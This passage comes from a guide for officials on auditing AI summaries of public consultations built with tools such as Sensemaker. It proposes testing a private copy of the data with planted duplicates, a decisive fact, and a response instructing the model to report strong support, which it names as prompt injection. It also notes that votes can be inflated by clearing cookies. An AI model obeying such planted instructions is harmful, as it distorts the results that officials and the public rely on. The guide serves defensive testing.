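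The official also needs to know how much the summaries vary when the data stays the same. Jigsaw reports that Sensemaker assigns statements to the same topics about 90% of the time when rerun, and provides a program that repeats the summarization. Suppose a claim appears in 18 of 20 summaries of the original data. If it appears in 17 of 20 after the data is changed, the tool has hardly responded to the change, but if it appears in only four, the tool has responded.

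In April 2025, a full Sensemaker analysis of about 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar, so 40 runs would have cost less than $40. Most of the expense is in having someone compare the summaries.

To run this test, the official needs access to the same model and prompt, which outsiders often lack, as in Canada's consultation. The test also doesn't check edits that officials made by hand. A tool can respond correctly to changes in large groups while ignoring changes in small ones.

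#### Planting submissions

A further proposal is to add invented responses to a private copy of the data. An official should never do this in a live consultation, where the responses could affect the real result. Three additions are especially useful:

- **Duplicates.** Add 100 copies of one response, then try 100 differently worded responses that make the same point. If the rule counts people, both should have the same effect. Mahajan removed near-duplicates before his analysis, which is sensible for studying the range of opinion but would reduce 100 neighbours who sent the same letter to a single response.
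- **Instructions to the model.** Add a response that tells the model to report strong support for a proposal. The summary's conclusions should stay the same. Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*.
- **A decisive fact.** Add one response explaining that a popular option is illegal, and see whether the summary mentions it. This tests for the rare omissions that a random sample is likely to miss.

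Sensemaker offers some protection against planted ideas because it excludes ideas with fewer than 20 votes when it describes common ground and differences of opinion. A planted idea with no votes can't appear there, but it could still affect the themes, which depend only on text. Someone might also be able to cast all 20 votes themselves by repeatedly clearing their cookies. Gelauff excluded two Polis conversations from his study over concerns about the integrity of their votes.

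Passing these tests is only modest reassurance. If a planted instruction works in 5% of runs, it has a 36% chance of failing in all 20 test runs. A real attacker may also use wording the official didn't think of.

### Choosing checks for one day

The table shows what each check can find.

| Check | False statement | Omission | Selection | Unstated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Wrong figures | Missing results, but not reasons | Favourable figures chosen over others | Yes, if the official tries several rules |
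| Following links | Invented claims | No | No | No |
| Random sample audit | Badly wrong percentages | Common points | Sometimes, if the missing points favour one side | No |
| Reconstruction | If it misleads readers about the result | If it affects the result | If it misleads readers about the result | If readers can't name a winner |
| Altered data | Claims that don't follow the data | Groups whose removal changes nothing | Yes | Sometimes |
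| Planted submissions | Claims caused by an attack | Rare but decisive points | Effects of duplicates and instructions | How the tool counts duplicates |

An official with one day, one colleague and 5,000 responses can't do all of this. It makes sense to start with the checks most likely to overturn the decision:

1. **Half an hour.** Write down the options, the aggregation rule and any fact that would rule an option out. Save the final version of the summary.
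2. **Two hours.** If there are votes or ratings, recompute the result under the chosen rule and at least one alternative. If there are none, add this time to the sample audit.
3. **Three hours.** Audit 59 random responses. At two minutes each, listing their points takes about two hours, which leaves the colleague an hour to compare them with the summary.
4. **One hour.** Find the responses behind each claim that the decision depends on.
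5. **One hour.** Look for rare but decisive objections. Search all the responses for words such as "illegal" and "hospital", have a model flag anything that might rule out the leading option, and read what they find.

Tests with altered data and planted submissions are better run on old responses before the consultation opens, while the official can still change the tool or the prompt. Reconstruction can wait if there are votes, since recomputing the result from them already shows which option should win. If the summary favours a different option, the official should use the recomputed result and spend the rest of the day looking for objections to it.
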